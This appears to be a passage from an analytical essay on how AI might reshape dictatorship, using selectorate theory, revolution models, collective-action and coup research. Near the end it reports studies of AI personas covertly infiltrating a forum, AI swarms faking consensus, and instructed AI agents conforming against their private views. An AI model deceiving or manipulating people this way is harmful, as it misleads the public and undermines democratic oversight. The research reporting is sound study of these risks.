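Their prediction about time in office needs a further assumption, because rulers in the model never lose. The assumption is that rulers can use the money they have kept to get through a crisis, in which case those with small coalitions should last longer. Autocrats do stay in office about twice as long as democratic leaders on average. An autocrat's first years are the most dangerous, which fits the theory, since a new ruler's supporters don't yet know whom he will keep.

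### From one hundred supporters to ten

Suppose a ruler has revenue of 1,000, needs 100 supporters and has a selectorate of 1,000. If he spent all his revenue on his supporters, he could pay each of them 10, and a defector would have a 10% chance of a lasting place among a challenger's supporters. If AI then lets him rule with 10 supporters, paying each of them 10 costs 100 in total, and a defector's chance falls to 1%.

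This looks like a saving of nine-tenths, but a challenger who takes over the same AI systems also needs only 10 supporters. He can offer them 100 each, and the ruler has to compete with that. The loyalty formula takes this into account. If people value next year's payment at nine-tenths of one today, the ruler's costs are:

| | W | S | Defector's chance of a lasting place | Least the ruler must spend | Pay per supporter |
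|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 110 | 1.1 |
| AI cuts the coalition | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 101 | 10.1 |
| Only 20 people can run the AI | 10 | 20 | 50% | 182 | 18.2 |

Cutting the coalition to 10 supporters lowers the ruler's total payments by only 9, because each remaining supporter gets about nine times as much as before. If only 20 people can run the AI systems and the ruler needs 10 of them, he pays 65% more in total for loyalty than he did before he had AI, because a defector has an even chance of keeping his place under the next ruler and so has much less to fear from changing sides.

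A ruler who has been buying support with public goods would save far more. The public good is worth $20 to everyone, and 100 supporters prefer it to cash. They would still enjoy it if a new ruler dropped them, so they have nothing to lose by defecting, and the ruler has to spend all $1,000 to match the challenger's best offer. Once he needs only 10 supporters, he can switch to private goods and spend $101. On these assumptions, a ruler with a broad coalition gains much more from AI than a dictator who already rules through bribes.

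The saving also depends on whether a challenger could use the AI before taking power. If it obeyed only the present ruler, a challenger might still need 100 people to overthrow him, and could offer each of them just 10. The ruler could then keep his 10 supporters by giving them about 10 in total. This example goes beyond the original model, in which both sides need the same number of supporters, but it shows how valuable an AI that obeyed only the ruler would be to him.

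Cutting the number of supporters from 100 to 10 could be dangerous for the ruler. In the last year before the change, the ruler still needs all 100, but the supporters know that most of them will soon lose their places. If each has a 10% chance of staying, keeping them loyal that year costs about 183 instead of 110, by the same reasoning. If the 90 who will be removed know who they are, as supporters in the model could, the cost rises to about 982, almost everything the ruler has. The ruler would therefore want to keep the plans secret, or to automate so gradually that no large group saw its removal coming.

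Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, thinks autocrats will face a problem similar to the case in which only 20 people can run the AI. AI could replace disloyal subordinates, but a small technical staff would still have to build, maintain and retrain the systems. He and the security researcher Bruce Schneier call these people "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who sold the throne. When IT specialists began leaving Russia in 2022, the government deferred their conscription, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. Gunitsky argues that a regime has to keep the whole pool of engineers because it can't know in advance which ones it will need.

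The Russian case shows that scarce engineers can get better terms, but it is weaker evidence that they threaten the ruler. Banks and factories need IT workers too, so the government had reason to keep them even if none worked on surveillance. A ruler could also train more engineers, which would enlarge S and make each engineer easier to replace. One researcher told Gunitsky that AI systems would soon be able to maintain themselves, in which case the 20 might lose all their leverage.

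### When the ruler needs almost nobody

*The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) repeats the theory's usual statement that the winning coalition (W) is no larger than the selectorate, and the selectorate is no larger than the country's resident population. The theory also requires the coalition to have at least as many members as there are leaders, so with a single leader W can fall to one.

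If that one person is someone other than the ruler, such as an engineer who gives the AI its orders, the price of loyalty depends on how many others could do the job. With 1,000 qualified engineers to choose from, the price is still about 100. A challenger could offer one person the entire revenue, so the chosen engineer gets what 10 supporters would otherwise have shared. If nobody else can do the job, S is also one. A challenger would have to keep the same engineer, who would therefore risk nothing by defecting, so the ruler has to pay the full 1,000. In the original model, as long as there is someone to bribe, cutting the coalition cannot bring the cost below about 100, however many replacements there are.

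If the ruler is the only member of his coalition, the theory stops working, because a challenger has to win over at least one coalition member and there is nobody but the ruler. In the basic model, he then can't lose and has no reason to provide public goods to keep supporters. Revolt, invasion, assassination or disobedient AI could still end his rule, but the model leaves these out. A one-person coalition is the extreme form of what Stead and Hobbs call unitary leadership.

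Some dictators do best with no regular deputy, according to a model described by the political scientist Scott Gehlbach. He calls this the Idi Amin Principle, after the ruler of Uganda, who had no regular right-hand man in eight years. A dictator is likely to go without a deputy if he is too incompetent to be confident of winning a power struggle, because a deputy would then demand too much in return for not staging a coup. He is also likely to do so if power is especially lucrative. AI could encourage more rulers to go without deputies by making power more valuable and doing some of a deputy's work. But Amin still needed soldiers, and he fell in 1979 when Tanzania's army defeated them.

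The theory also takes W as given by a country's institutions and does not explain how it came to be that size. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues work out what size each group would prefer. Rulers want a small coalition and a large selectorate. People outside the coalition want the opposite, because they get only public goods. Members of a small coalition want it to shrink further, provided they keep their places, because they would share the rewards with fewer people. A general who is sure of his place might therefore help the ruler automate other generals' jobs. Once a coalition is large enough, its members would rather expand it and make the ruler work harder.

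In a democracy, AI cannot reduce the number of supporters a leader needs just by doing the work that voters used to do, because their votes would still count. A leader who wants to govern with fewer supporters has to break or change the rules, and then needs another coalition to enforce the change. When Yoon Suk Yeol sent troops to South Korea's parliament, his voters mattered less than a few commanders and police chiefs. AI could reduce the number of people needed for this kind of enforcement, which would make it easier for a leader to stop depending on voters.

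Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* later added the threat of revolution to the theory. A ruler facing this threat may suppress public goods that help rebels organise, such as freedom of assembly, or provide more public goods to appease them. His choice depends partly on where his revenue comes from.

Supporters can also hurt a ruler without backing a rival. In the original model, a ruler whose supporters all abandon him still survives unless a challenger can assemble a winning coalition. But engineers could shut down a surveillance system without agreeing on who should rule next. Sharp's theory of withdrawn cooperation covers this case better. The table may therefore understate what 20 irreplaceable people could demand, especially if they acted together.

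### A dispute over the evidence

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) drew so much attention partly because it claimed to have found what makes democracy work. In its data, countries with larger coalitions had better health, more education and more civil liberties, and coalition size seemed to explain these differences better than democracy did.

*Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) found a mistake in the statistics of *The Logic of Political Survival*. Large coalitions and democracy usually occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. The book's analysis was meant to control for democracy, but it included only the part of democracy that coalition size could not predict. Any benefit that the two might share therefore counted as an effect of coalition size, exactly as it would have with no control for democracy.

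When Clarke and Stone corrected this, 33 of 70 results no longer supported the theory. Of these, 28 were no longer statistically significant, and five were significant in the opposite direction. The book had estimated that people in countries with the largest coalitions lived about 13.5 years longer than those in countries with the smallest, more than four times the corrected estimate.

Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accepted the criticism of their original method, but not the conclusion. In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), they ran new tests that controlled for other elements of democracy. Coalition size had a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public and private goods. It also explained more than the other elements of democracy did for 25 of them.

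The reply restores much of the support for the claim that coalition size matters, but it depends on separating W from the rest of democracy, and the original measure of W came from data on how democratic countries were. It gives less support to the example with 20 engineers, which depends on the ratio W/S. Clarke and Stone note that W and W/S had a correlation of 0.99 in the original data, so it is hard to tell from those data whether replaceable supporters are cheaper than irreplaceable ones. When they tried another measure of W/S, only two of 29 results supported the theory, while 10 went significantly against it.

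Measurement is harder still in dictatorships. Gallagher and Hanson, in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, doubt that the selectorate and winning coalition are useful ideas where no effective institutions govern succession. They also argue that poor measurement casts doubt on the book's claims about how long rulers survive. They consider the theory's assumptions too restrictive and call the theory "a blunt instrument" for understanding authoritarian rule.

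The original measure gave W only five possible values, based on features such as the type of regime and how competitively it chose its leaders. If a dictator replaced most of his security chiefs with software but left those institutions alone, his score would stay the same. A researcher who relied on the measure could therefore miss the change that the dispensability claim describes.

The theory also assumes that all supporters want the same things. Jessica Weeks gives a reason to doubt this in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), which examines why some dictatorships start more wars than others. She argues that insiders in some dictatorships can hold their leaders to account, and that civilian officials are more sceptical of military force than the officers who support a junta. Two coalitions of the same size may therefore push a ruler towards different policies. If engineers replaced generals,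 a ruler's policies might change even if he needed as many supporters as before.

Individual cases also fit selectorate theory only loosely. The Soviet Union had a small ruling group but provided free health care and free university education. Oman's rulers greatly improved public health without having to win an election. A ruler may provide such benefits to prevent revolt, raise output or follow an ideology, and the theory alone does not cover all these motives.

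### New supporters made rich by AI

A ruler who can't reduce the number of supporters he needs may still be able to choose more dependent ones. *The Road to Repression* (2025), by the political scientist José Kaire, examines a similar problem in dictatorships that opened their economies to trade and private business. Repression increased in about half of autocracies, although many Western policymakers had expected these reforms to weaken dictators. Kaire argues that party officials and officers feared losing influence to the newly rich. Where these insiders were strong enough to threaten a coup, rulers reassured them by attacking the opposition. In Mexico, presidents cracked down on opponents they had long tolerated to compensate the ruling party's elite for accepting reforms.

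Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, suggests that AI could free rulers from depending on the established elite. A new source of wealth gives a leader the chance to bring in new allies and weaken that elite. He thinks China is the most relevant case. One of Xi Jinping's closest allies heads the commission that oversees science and technology, and the state has promoted AI firms that share Xi's priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. If the owners of the favoured firms owe their success to Xi, they could give him another base of support.

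In selectorate theory, the ruler would be enlarging the selectorate, S. Suppose he needs 10 supporters from the 20 people who can run his AI systems, and he promotes another 20 who could do the job equally well. A defector's chance of a lasting place falls from 50% to 25%, and the cost of loyalty falls from 182 to 129. As Emerson's rule implies, the new people don't have to join the coalition to have this effect.

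The old elite may be able to stop this while it is still strong. Kaire's book implies that a ruler might first have to secure its consent with more repression. But *Can't coalesce, can't constrain* (Kaire 2022) argues that members of a regime can lose their influence over a dictator if they lack cohesion, however widely he shares power. A hundred generals may each wait for someone else to take the risk of resisting him. Ten engineers who work in the same building would agree on a plan more easily and be less likely to assume that someone else will act.

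Kaire himself says nobody yet knows how far AI will change the balance between leaders and established elites. The Chinese evidence shows how Xi is trying to control the industry, but it doesn't show that generals or party officials have lost influence because of it. New elites may also stop depending on the ruler. An entrepreneur may owe his fortune to the ruler at first, but if the police come to rely on software that only his company can run, he will be as hard to replace as any general.

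## The threat of revolt as a reason to share power

Most people in a dictatorship are outside the winning coalition, and in the original selectorate theory they have no way to hurt the ruler. In practice they can revolt, and rulers have sometimes shared power to prevent it. In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001), the economists Acemoglu and Robinson tried to explain why a ruler who fears revolt would grant the vote, when handing out money seems like a smaller concession.

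### Why money is not enough

Acemoglu (2026), in *Lectures 8 and 9. Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, sets out a simple version of the model. A rich minority rules a poor majority. The rich receive a share θ of all income and the poor receive the rest, 1 − θ. A revolt always succeeds, but it permanently destroys a share μ of the economy. The poor then get everything that is left, 1 − μ, and the rich get nothing. Revolt pays if:

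1 − μ > 1 − θ, or more simply θ > μ

The *revolution constraint* applies when the poor would gain from a revolt. Suppose the rich take half of all income, and a revolt would destroy 40% of the economy and give the poor the rest. Out of every 100 units of income, the poor get 50 now and would get 60 after a revolt, so the constraint applies. If a revolt would destroy 60%, they would get only 40, and the rich could ignore them.

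The poor can't revolt whenever they like, because they can seldom organise in large enough numbers. Their chance comes only now and then, for instance in an economic crisis. The model then runs as follows:

1. Everyone learns whether the poor are able to revolt this year.
2. The rich decide whether to use force, which is costly but always works.
3. If they don't use force, they either grant the vote or stay in power and choose how much to pay the poor.
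4. The poor decide whether to revolt.

Paying the poor seems the obvious choice, but the rich have no reason to go on paying once the danger has passed. The poor know this, so they count only on the payments they will get in dangerous years. If each payment is *x*, the chance of a dangerous year is *q*, and people value next year's income at β times this year's, the promise is worth the same as a yearly income of:

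x[1 − β(1 − q)]

In the example, the poor need another 10 a year to be as well off as after a revolt. Suppose 10 is also the most that taxes can take from the rich before the damage to the economy outweighs the gain to the poor. If every second year is dangerous and β is 0.9, a promise of 10 is worth only 5.5 a year, so the poor would revolt even though the rich were offering all they could.

Democracy solves this problem because voters will tax the rich in safe years too. The poor then get 60 every year and gain nothing from revolt. In Acemoglu's terms, the vote turns *de facto* power, which comes from being able to cause trouble and soon fades, into *de jure* power, which rests on formal institutions and lasts longer. People therefore need the vote most when they can seldom threaten revolt, because if they could revolt every year, the rich would have to keep paying them anyway.

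The rich may still prefer force. Suppose a crackdown costs them a share κ of that year's income. Democracy costs them 10 every year, while crackdowns cost them 50κ only in years when revolt threatens. If it threatens every second year, they choose force when κ is below about 36%. If it threatens every fifth year, they choose force when κ is below about 71%, because they pay for crackdowns less often. So if AI surveillance made chances to revolt rarer, it would make the rich more likely to choose force, even if each crackdown cost as much as before.

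Greater inequality (a larger θ) gives the poor more to gain from revolt, but also more to gain from voting, which makes democracy more expensive for the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson expect democracy at middling levels of inequality, because the poor have no reason to revolt in very equal societies and the rich would rather fight than accept democracy in very unequal ones.

In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, Boix (2021) expects democracy to do best where people are most equal. He starts from the fact that democracy lasts only if people can accept losing elections. The rich can accept it more easily if the majority has little reason to tax them heavily, or if they can move their wealth abroad. They also mind taxes less as they get richer. They weigh all this against how hard it would be to keep everyone else from voting, which depends on the weapons and information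 each side has.

Boix expects AI to increase inequality, but also to make wealth more mobile, because people can use digital know-how anywhere. Von Knebel's comparison of AI wealth with oil fits data centres better than software.

### Poorer rebels with worse odds

If AI moves income from wages to the owners of capital, θ will rise and the poor will have more reason to revolt. But AI may also make revolts fail, which never happens in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. A simple extension, which is not part of their work, is to suppose that a revolt succeeds with probability π and that rebels who fail lose everything. Revolt then pays if:

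π(1 − μ) > 1 − θ

With θ = 0.5, μ = 0.4 and π = 1, the poor expect 0.6 if they revolt and 0.5 if they don't, so they gain from revolt, as before. They no longer gain if π, the chance of success, falls below five in six. If AI raises the rich's share to 0.8, the poor have only 0.2 to lose, and they gain from revolt as long as π exceeds one third. If the rich take 0.95, a chance of just over one in twelve is enough.

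AI could therefore make people desperate enough to revolt at very poor odds, and a ruler who relied on force alone would have to reduce those odds faster than inequality grew. A ruler could also pay people not to revolt, which would be cheaper if their odds were worse. With θ = 0.8 and an even chance of success, revolt is worth 30 out of every 100 to the poor, who already have 20, so the rich would have to give them another 10. If the chance of success, π, fell to 0.35, the rich could keep the peace by giving them just 1 more, which would leave most people hardly any better off.

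The extension treats the poor as one person making one bet. But people decide separately whether to join a revolt, and many would rather let others take the risk. Failure is also worse for a leader who faces execution than for a marcher who can slip away home.

AI might affect μ as well. A ruler who could disable the systems that run the country's farms and factories could threaten to leave rebels with very little, which would deter revolt as effectively as a larger army.

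Privately owned weapons may not make a revolt much more likely to succeed. Von Knebel notes that Libyans owned about 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, but still needed NATO's air power to bring down Gaddafi in 2011. A revolt that would probably fail can still protect people if the ruler would lose a lot by crushing it, which is why κ matters so much. Machines that replaced riot police would reduce this loss directly, and they would also spare the ruler the concessions that armies demand for rescuing him.

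### Riots, reform and rulers' mistakes

England's Great Reform Act of 1832 gives researchers an unusually good test of whether fear of revolt leads to reform. Farm labourers began the Swing riots in Kent in August 1830, and the riots peaked between two general elections. The second election, in 1831, was in effect a referendum on changing who could vote. The Whigs and a few Radicals wanted reform, and nearly all Tories opposed it.

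Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies. Each additional riot was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the share of seats that reformers won there, after allowing for earlier results. The reformers' share rose from 42.9% to 56.6%, and this association accounts on average for about 5 of those nearly 14 points.

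Aidt and Franck used each constituency's distance by road from Sevenoaks, the village where the riots began, because riots might have been more common in places that already leaned towards reform. Labourers joined in when they saw or heard of others rioting, so the unrest spread along the roads, and places further away had less of it for reasons unrelated to their politics. The estimated effect was about five times as large with this method. Places near Sevenoaks are also near London, which could distort the result, so Aidt and Franck allowed for links to the capital. They also found that the riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which was held before most of the riots.

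The Act fits the theory less well. It raised the electorate from about 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, and the labourers who had rioted did not get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory can allow for this, because if the poor need middle-class leaders, giving the middle class the vote may be enough to prevent a revolution. But the Whig government that passed the Act had also put down the labourers' riots by force.

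Members of parliament also seem to have worried less about rural unrest than voters did. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck studied the March 1831 vote, which the reform bill survived by 302 to 301. Rural riots had no detectable effect on how members voted, perhaps because most did not live in the places they represented. Violence in towns had some effect, but petitions and peaceful meetings mattered more. Members were also more likely to support the bill if their county stood to gain seats. The prime minister, Charles Grey, said he wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution", but he could not have won the vote through fear alone. A ruler whom AI had made safe from revolt might still give way to petitions, but he would have one less reason to consider them.

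The cross-country evidence that rulers deliberately traded power for safety is weaker still. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, examined 316 episodes of democratisation between 1800 and 2015 and judged how well several theories explained each one. Depending on how he defined democracy, at least one theory in which rulers chose to share power probably fitted 22–39% of cases. In 67–85%, rulers had probably helped bring about democracy by mistake.

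Some of these rulers misjudged their own people. Louis-Philippe of France underestimated the opposition in 1848 until it was too late to compromise with it or crush it. Augusto Pinochet of Chile overestimated his popularity and lost a vote he had expected to win. Others started wars they could not win, as Leopoldo Galtieri did in Argentina, or made reforms they could not control, as Mikhail Gorbachev did in the Soviet Union.

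Treisman looked only at cases in which democracy arrived, so his figures don't show how often a ruler's mistake leads to it, and mistakes are easier to see after a ruler has fallen. A mistake may also bring a ruler down only because people were already prepared to revolt. Treisman found that unrest was common before democratisation, and he cites a study of 348 extensions of the vote that found that they were more common after unrest. But he also cites a study of 16 Western cases that found significant evidence of fear of revolution in only two. Unrest seems to help bring about reform, but there is much less evidence that rulers grant the vote because nobody would trust their promises.

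If mistakes matter this much, AI could protect dictators without the use of force. A system that measured public opinion accurately might have warned Louis-Philippe and Pinochet in time. Such warnings might not reach a ruler, however. Egorov and Sonin (2024) observe in *Authoritarian Institutions* that dictators tend to surround themselves with loyal but incompetent people. They also point out that a dictator may refuse even a limited reform that would benefit him because he fears it will lead to his removal. Better forecasts might tell him which reforms were safe, so that he could make concessions and, unlike Gorbachev, keep control.

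### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence on AI and unrest is about facial recognition, an earlier generation of the technology. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compares 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with local governments' purchases from facial-recognition companies. The purchase records come from a set of nearly three million public contracts.

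When local unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies, police and other security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more of the technology in the next quarter. Both might have risen for some other reason, such as fast economic growth, so Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis using only unrest they could predict from local weather, which affects whether people protest. That gave a larger effect, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

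To test whether the purchases worked, they looked at what happened when the weather again favoured unrest. In places with one standard deviation more facial recognition, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where agencies had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by half. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments. Still, nobody assigned the technology at random, so some other difference between places could explain part of the result.

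In the model's terms, the technology could have made protest less likely to succeed or reduced the resources needed for crackdowns. There is some evidence for the second effect. Police forces that bought facial recognition hired fewer people a year later, and more of their recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. The software replaced only some police work, since officers still had to act on what it found.

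Companies that won security contracts after local unrest also released about 49% more software over the next two years, including products for ordinary businesses. Spending on repression may therefore have helped fund better tools for it. Beraja and colleagues do not argue that AI is the main reason for China's stability, and most of the events they counted were far from revolutions. They measured unrest but not concessions, so it is unclear whether people who protested less also got less from their local governments, as Acemoglu and Robinson's theory predicts.

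### Could cheaper repression undo a democracy?

Democracy is permanent in the simplest version of the model, but in the 2001 version the rich can take power back. Voters cannot credibly promise to keep taxes low, just as the rich could not credibly promise to keep paying, and Acemoglu and Robinson point to many Latin American coups that aimed to reduce redistribution. The economics blogger afinetheorem explains in *A Theory of Democratic Transitions* (2016) that coups are rare in the model because each one damages the economy.

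The cost of repression also affects whether the rich gain from a coup, because afterwards they have to control people who have just lost the vote. In the earlier example, democracy costs the rich 10 a year. If they needed a crackdown every second year, and each one cost 40% of their annual income of 50, repression would also cost them an average of 10 a year, so they would have no reason to stage a coup. If AI halved the cost of a crackdown, replacing democracy with repression would save them 5 a year. With β at 0.9, that saving is worth about 45 today, so they would gain from any coup that cost them less than nine-tenths of a year's income.

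Voters who anticipated this could protect democracy by taxing the rich only 5 a year. Elections would continue, but the vote would be worth half as much to the poor. Cheaper repression could therefore weaken a democracy even if no one resorted to it.

This example assumes that the rich would control the machines after a coup. In a democracy, the elected government controls them before any coup and could use them to stop the plotters. The greater danger may then come from a leader already in office who no longer wants to face fair elections. Von Knebel cites research which found that only about one in five democracies that start to become more autocratic avoid breaking down.

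Boix is more hopeful about rich countries. He counts 69 collapses of democracy between 1800 and 2007, none in a country with an income per head above $10,000 in 1996 prices. He acknowledges that high incomes might have protected democracy only because they usually came with greater equality, which AI could reverse. He replies that later research found no harmful effect of inequality on democracy in highly developed countries. That finding is reassuring about the inequality of the past century, but the rich in all of those countries still needed workers.

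Boix also expects elections to help democracies recover, because politicians who ignore people harmed by AI risk losing office. This works less well if the owners of AI can buy influence. In the United States, the richest 0.01% of households gave 10–15% of all federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40% in 2012.

Acemoglu's lectures include a model in which the elite responds to democracy by spending more on influence of this kind. In its basic form, the extra spending completely cancels the power people gained from the vote. A smaller elite finds this easier, because each member keeps more of the benefit. His example is villages in the Indian state of Maharashtra, where elections are free and people trust them, but landowners from the leading caste dominate local politics. Wages are lower in the villages they control. If a few owners of AI had this much influence over an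 elected government, they could keep most of their income without a coup or repression.

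## The costs of organising, for rulers and for the ruled

A few owners of AI could agree in one meeting on what they want from a government. The millions of people who would lose as a result would find it much harder to act together, even if they all agreed. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not work for a shared goal unless someone forces them to or rewards them separately for taking part.

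Suppose removing a ruler would be worth $10,000 to each of a million people, and each protester raises the chance of success by one in a million. Protesting is then worth one cent to each person who takes the risk, and anyone who stays at home gets the same $10,000 if the others win. If five generals could remove the ruler, with the same $10,000 at stake for each, and each adds a fifth to the chance of success, taking part is worth $2,000 to each general.

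A ruler has largely solved this problem on his own side, because he can pay his officials and punish those who shirk. His opponents can seldom do either. Olson thought that even labour unions usually need some form of compulsory membership to survive. His theory predicts fewer protests than actually happen, since people also march out of anger or duty, or because their friends are going. But it helps explain why people may not protest even when nearly all of them hate their ruler.

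### One missing protester

Protesting gets safer as the crowd grows, because the police can arrest only so many people. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave each person a *threshold*, the number of others who must join before that person will. He imagined 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts a riot alone, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

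Now suppose the police frighten the person with threshold 1, so that she waits for two others instead of one. The first person riots, but nobody else will join until at least two people are rioting. The average threshold has risen by only 0.01, but the number of rioters has fallen from 100 to one.

Real crowds are probably less fragile. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to such small changes. A crowd can also have more people than it needs to keep growing. Suppose there are 200 people, two at each threshold. If the police arrest the two people with threshold 0 in advance, nobody protests. If they wait until the 100 people with thresholds below 50 have come out, they have to remove 51 of them to keep the rest at home. Arresting ten of the 200 at random beforehand would stop the protest only about one time in 400.

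A ruler gains much more from knowing who will act first than from knowing that most people are unhappy. He may still have to watch nearly everyone to find the first movers, since nobody's threshold for joining in is visible, and AI could make that affordable. Arrests can also backfire if they anger people enough to lower their thresholds.

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explained why thresholds are hard to observe. People who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak, so a government that seems unshakeable can lose its support after a minor event. Later that year, revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised even the people who took part in them. AI could help a ruler by inferring people's real opinions from their private messages, so that he would know how many opposed him while each of them still felt alone. It could also help him mislead them, because it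 makes propaganda cheaper. Edmond (2011), in *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*, models a regime that can pay for propaganda to make its overthrow look harder than it is.

Even accurate information may not be enough for people to act together. In an example from Chwe's *Rational Ritual* (2001), two colleagues are at opposite ends of a crowded bus when a friend on the pavement invites them both for a drink. Each wants to go only if the other does. Both hear the invitation, but if one can't tell whether the other heard it, she stays on the bus. They need *common knowledge*, which means that each knows about the invitation, each knows that the other knows, and so on.

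Rallies create common knowledge because everyone there can see everyone else. Chwe notes that censors typically crack down hardest on public communication. An AI assistant that privately told a million users how unpopular the government was would not create common knowledge unless they all knew that the others had heard it too.

### Officers who want to be on the winning side

Soldiers deciding whether to join a coup also watch one another. For *Seizing power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He argues that officers mostly back whoever they expect to win, so the outcome is not decided by which side is stronger, as in a battle, or more popular, as in an election. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that plotters therefore try to convince the army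 that almost all of it already supports them, for example by seizing the main radio station.

Singh's account helps explain why coups usually involve little bloodshed, since officers told him they did not want to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause. It also helps explain why the Soviet coup of August 1991 failed even though all the high-level officers supported it. But The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* objects that he puts too much weight on controlling information. Turkish plotters took over the state broadcaster in 2016 and still lost. In Ghana in 1967, plotters confused senior officers about what was happening, but loyal mid-ranking officers still arrested the plotters.

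Free riding matters less in a coup than in a mass revolt. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) models a coup in which the winners purge the losers, so waverers rush to pick a side. Extra people help only if they bring weapons, command of troops or closeness to the ruler. Capozza also finds that indiscriminate terror topples regimes while selective terror protects them. AI that identified disloyal officers would help a ruler use terror selectively.

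If AI agents replaced the officers, they would lack the human motives for changing sides, so a plotter's false broadcast might not set off a rush of defections. They would still need a rule for what to do when two people claim to be in command, and whoever wrote that rule might decide the outcome of a coup in advance. Plotters would try to forge whatever proof of authority the rule required.

Agents may conform even without such motives. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) set up group discussions in which 80% of the AI agents privately opposed a policy but had instructions to share their thoughts "while fitting in". With GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model, conformity was between 55% and 65% in groups of 10 to 40 agents. This is weak evidence about armies, because the agents had been told to fit in. But a designer who wanted military agents to cooperate smoothly might bring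 back some of the herd behaviour of human officers.

Replacing officers with AI agents would also make protest less dangerous to a ruler. *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* presents a model in which a protest helps members of the elite coordinate a coup by publicly signalling the ruler's weakness. AI agents with no interest in changing sides would not respond to that signal.

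### Finding allies and agreeing on terms

AI could help the ruled most with the ordinary work of organising, which rulers already have staff to do. It can find people with the same grievance, translate between them, draft plans and summarise what thousands of them want. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, note that citizens' assemblies typically have only 50 to 200 members and need venues, trained facilitators and pay for participants. With AI, the extra cost of each participant is mostly computing, which has become roughly ten times cheaper each year for work of the same quality. They also warn that AI summaries often underrepresent minority views.

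Researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether AI can also help people agree, with a system called the Habermas Machine. Participants write down their opinions on a political question. One language model drafts statements that the group might accept, and another predicts how strongly people will endorse them. The participants then criticise a draft, and the system revises it. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), 5,734 UK residents took part in April and May 2023. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators.

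*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that the process left groups less divided than before, though the revised statements gave minorities more weight than their numbers warranted. These results are good, but the participants had nothing at stake. People may also be reluctant to use such systems. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes another study in which participants were less willing to deliberate if AI was involved. People also still need time to read and reply. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that would deliberate on people's behalf.

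Going on strike is much harder than endorsing a statement, but AI could also help organise strikes by collecting conditional promises. Each person would privately tell a trusted system how many others had to join before they would. In the crowd where one person rioted alone, the system would find that everyone's condition is met if all 100 act at once, despite the gap in the thresholds, and could announce a date. But the system would also hold a list of everyone willing to rebel, in the order they would join, and a ruler who obtained it could use it to decide whom to arrest.

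A ruler could also use AI to bargain. Governments have usually had to negotiate with a movement through a few leaders, but AI agents could make separate offers to thousands of local organisers, giving each a private reason to stay at home. If the organisers were willing to share their offers, the movement could use its own agents to compare and expose them.

### Impostors

In the crowd with the missing protester, one convincing impostor could bring everyone out, because the people waiting for two others to join would think that two had. An impostor working for the ruler could instead offer to help with a protest and record who replied.

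*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes how large groups of AI personas might keep stable identities, coordinate with one another and adapt to the people they meet. They could make a fringe opinion look like a consensus, or work at the edges of social networks, where mobilisation often begins. The paper presents these as possible harms, and earlier campaigns run by people have had modest results. When Russia's Internet Research Agency posted on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and the posts had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

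*How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines a discontinued field experiment in which 34 AI personas posted more than 1,500 comments among real users of an online forum over four months. The personas inferred users' age, gender, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts and tailored their replies accordingly. This is good evidence that AI can do the work of infiltration, but not that it changes what people do.

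Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025), in *We Say You Want a Revolution*, traced more than 50 fake accounts on X that urged Iranians to revolt, and concluded that an Israeli government agency or its contractor most likely ran them. For three days in June 2025, the accounts posted videos, at least some of them manipulated, of people supposedly shouting "Death to Khamenei" from their balconies. On 23 June, while Israel was bombing Tehran's Evin Prison, one account posted an AI-generated video of the strike, and several news organisations took the video to be real. Half an hour after that post, the network began telling people to go to the prison and free the inmates. One of these calls had 46,000 views, but the campaign failed to bring people to the prison.

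The operators had in effect tried to fake the first protesters. A video may be less persuasive than a neighbour who is also going, especially when the destination is a prison that aircraft have just bombed. One failure doesn't show that better fakes would fail, but the number of views a video gets is clearly a bad measure of viewers' willingness to act.

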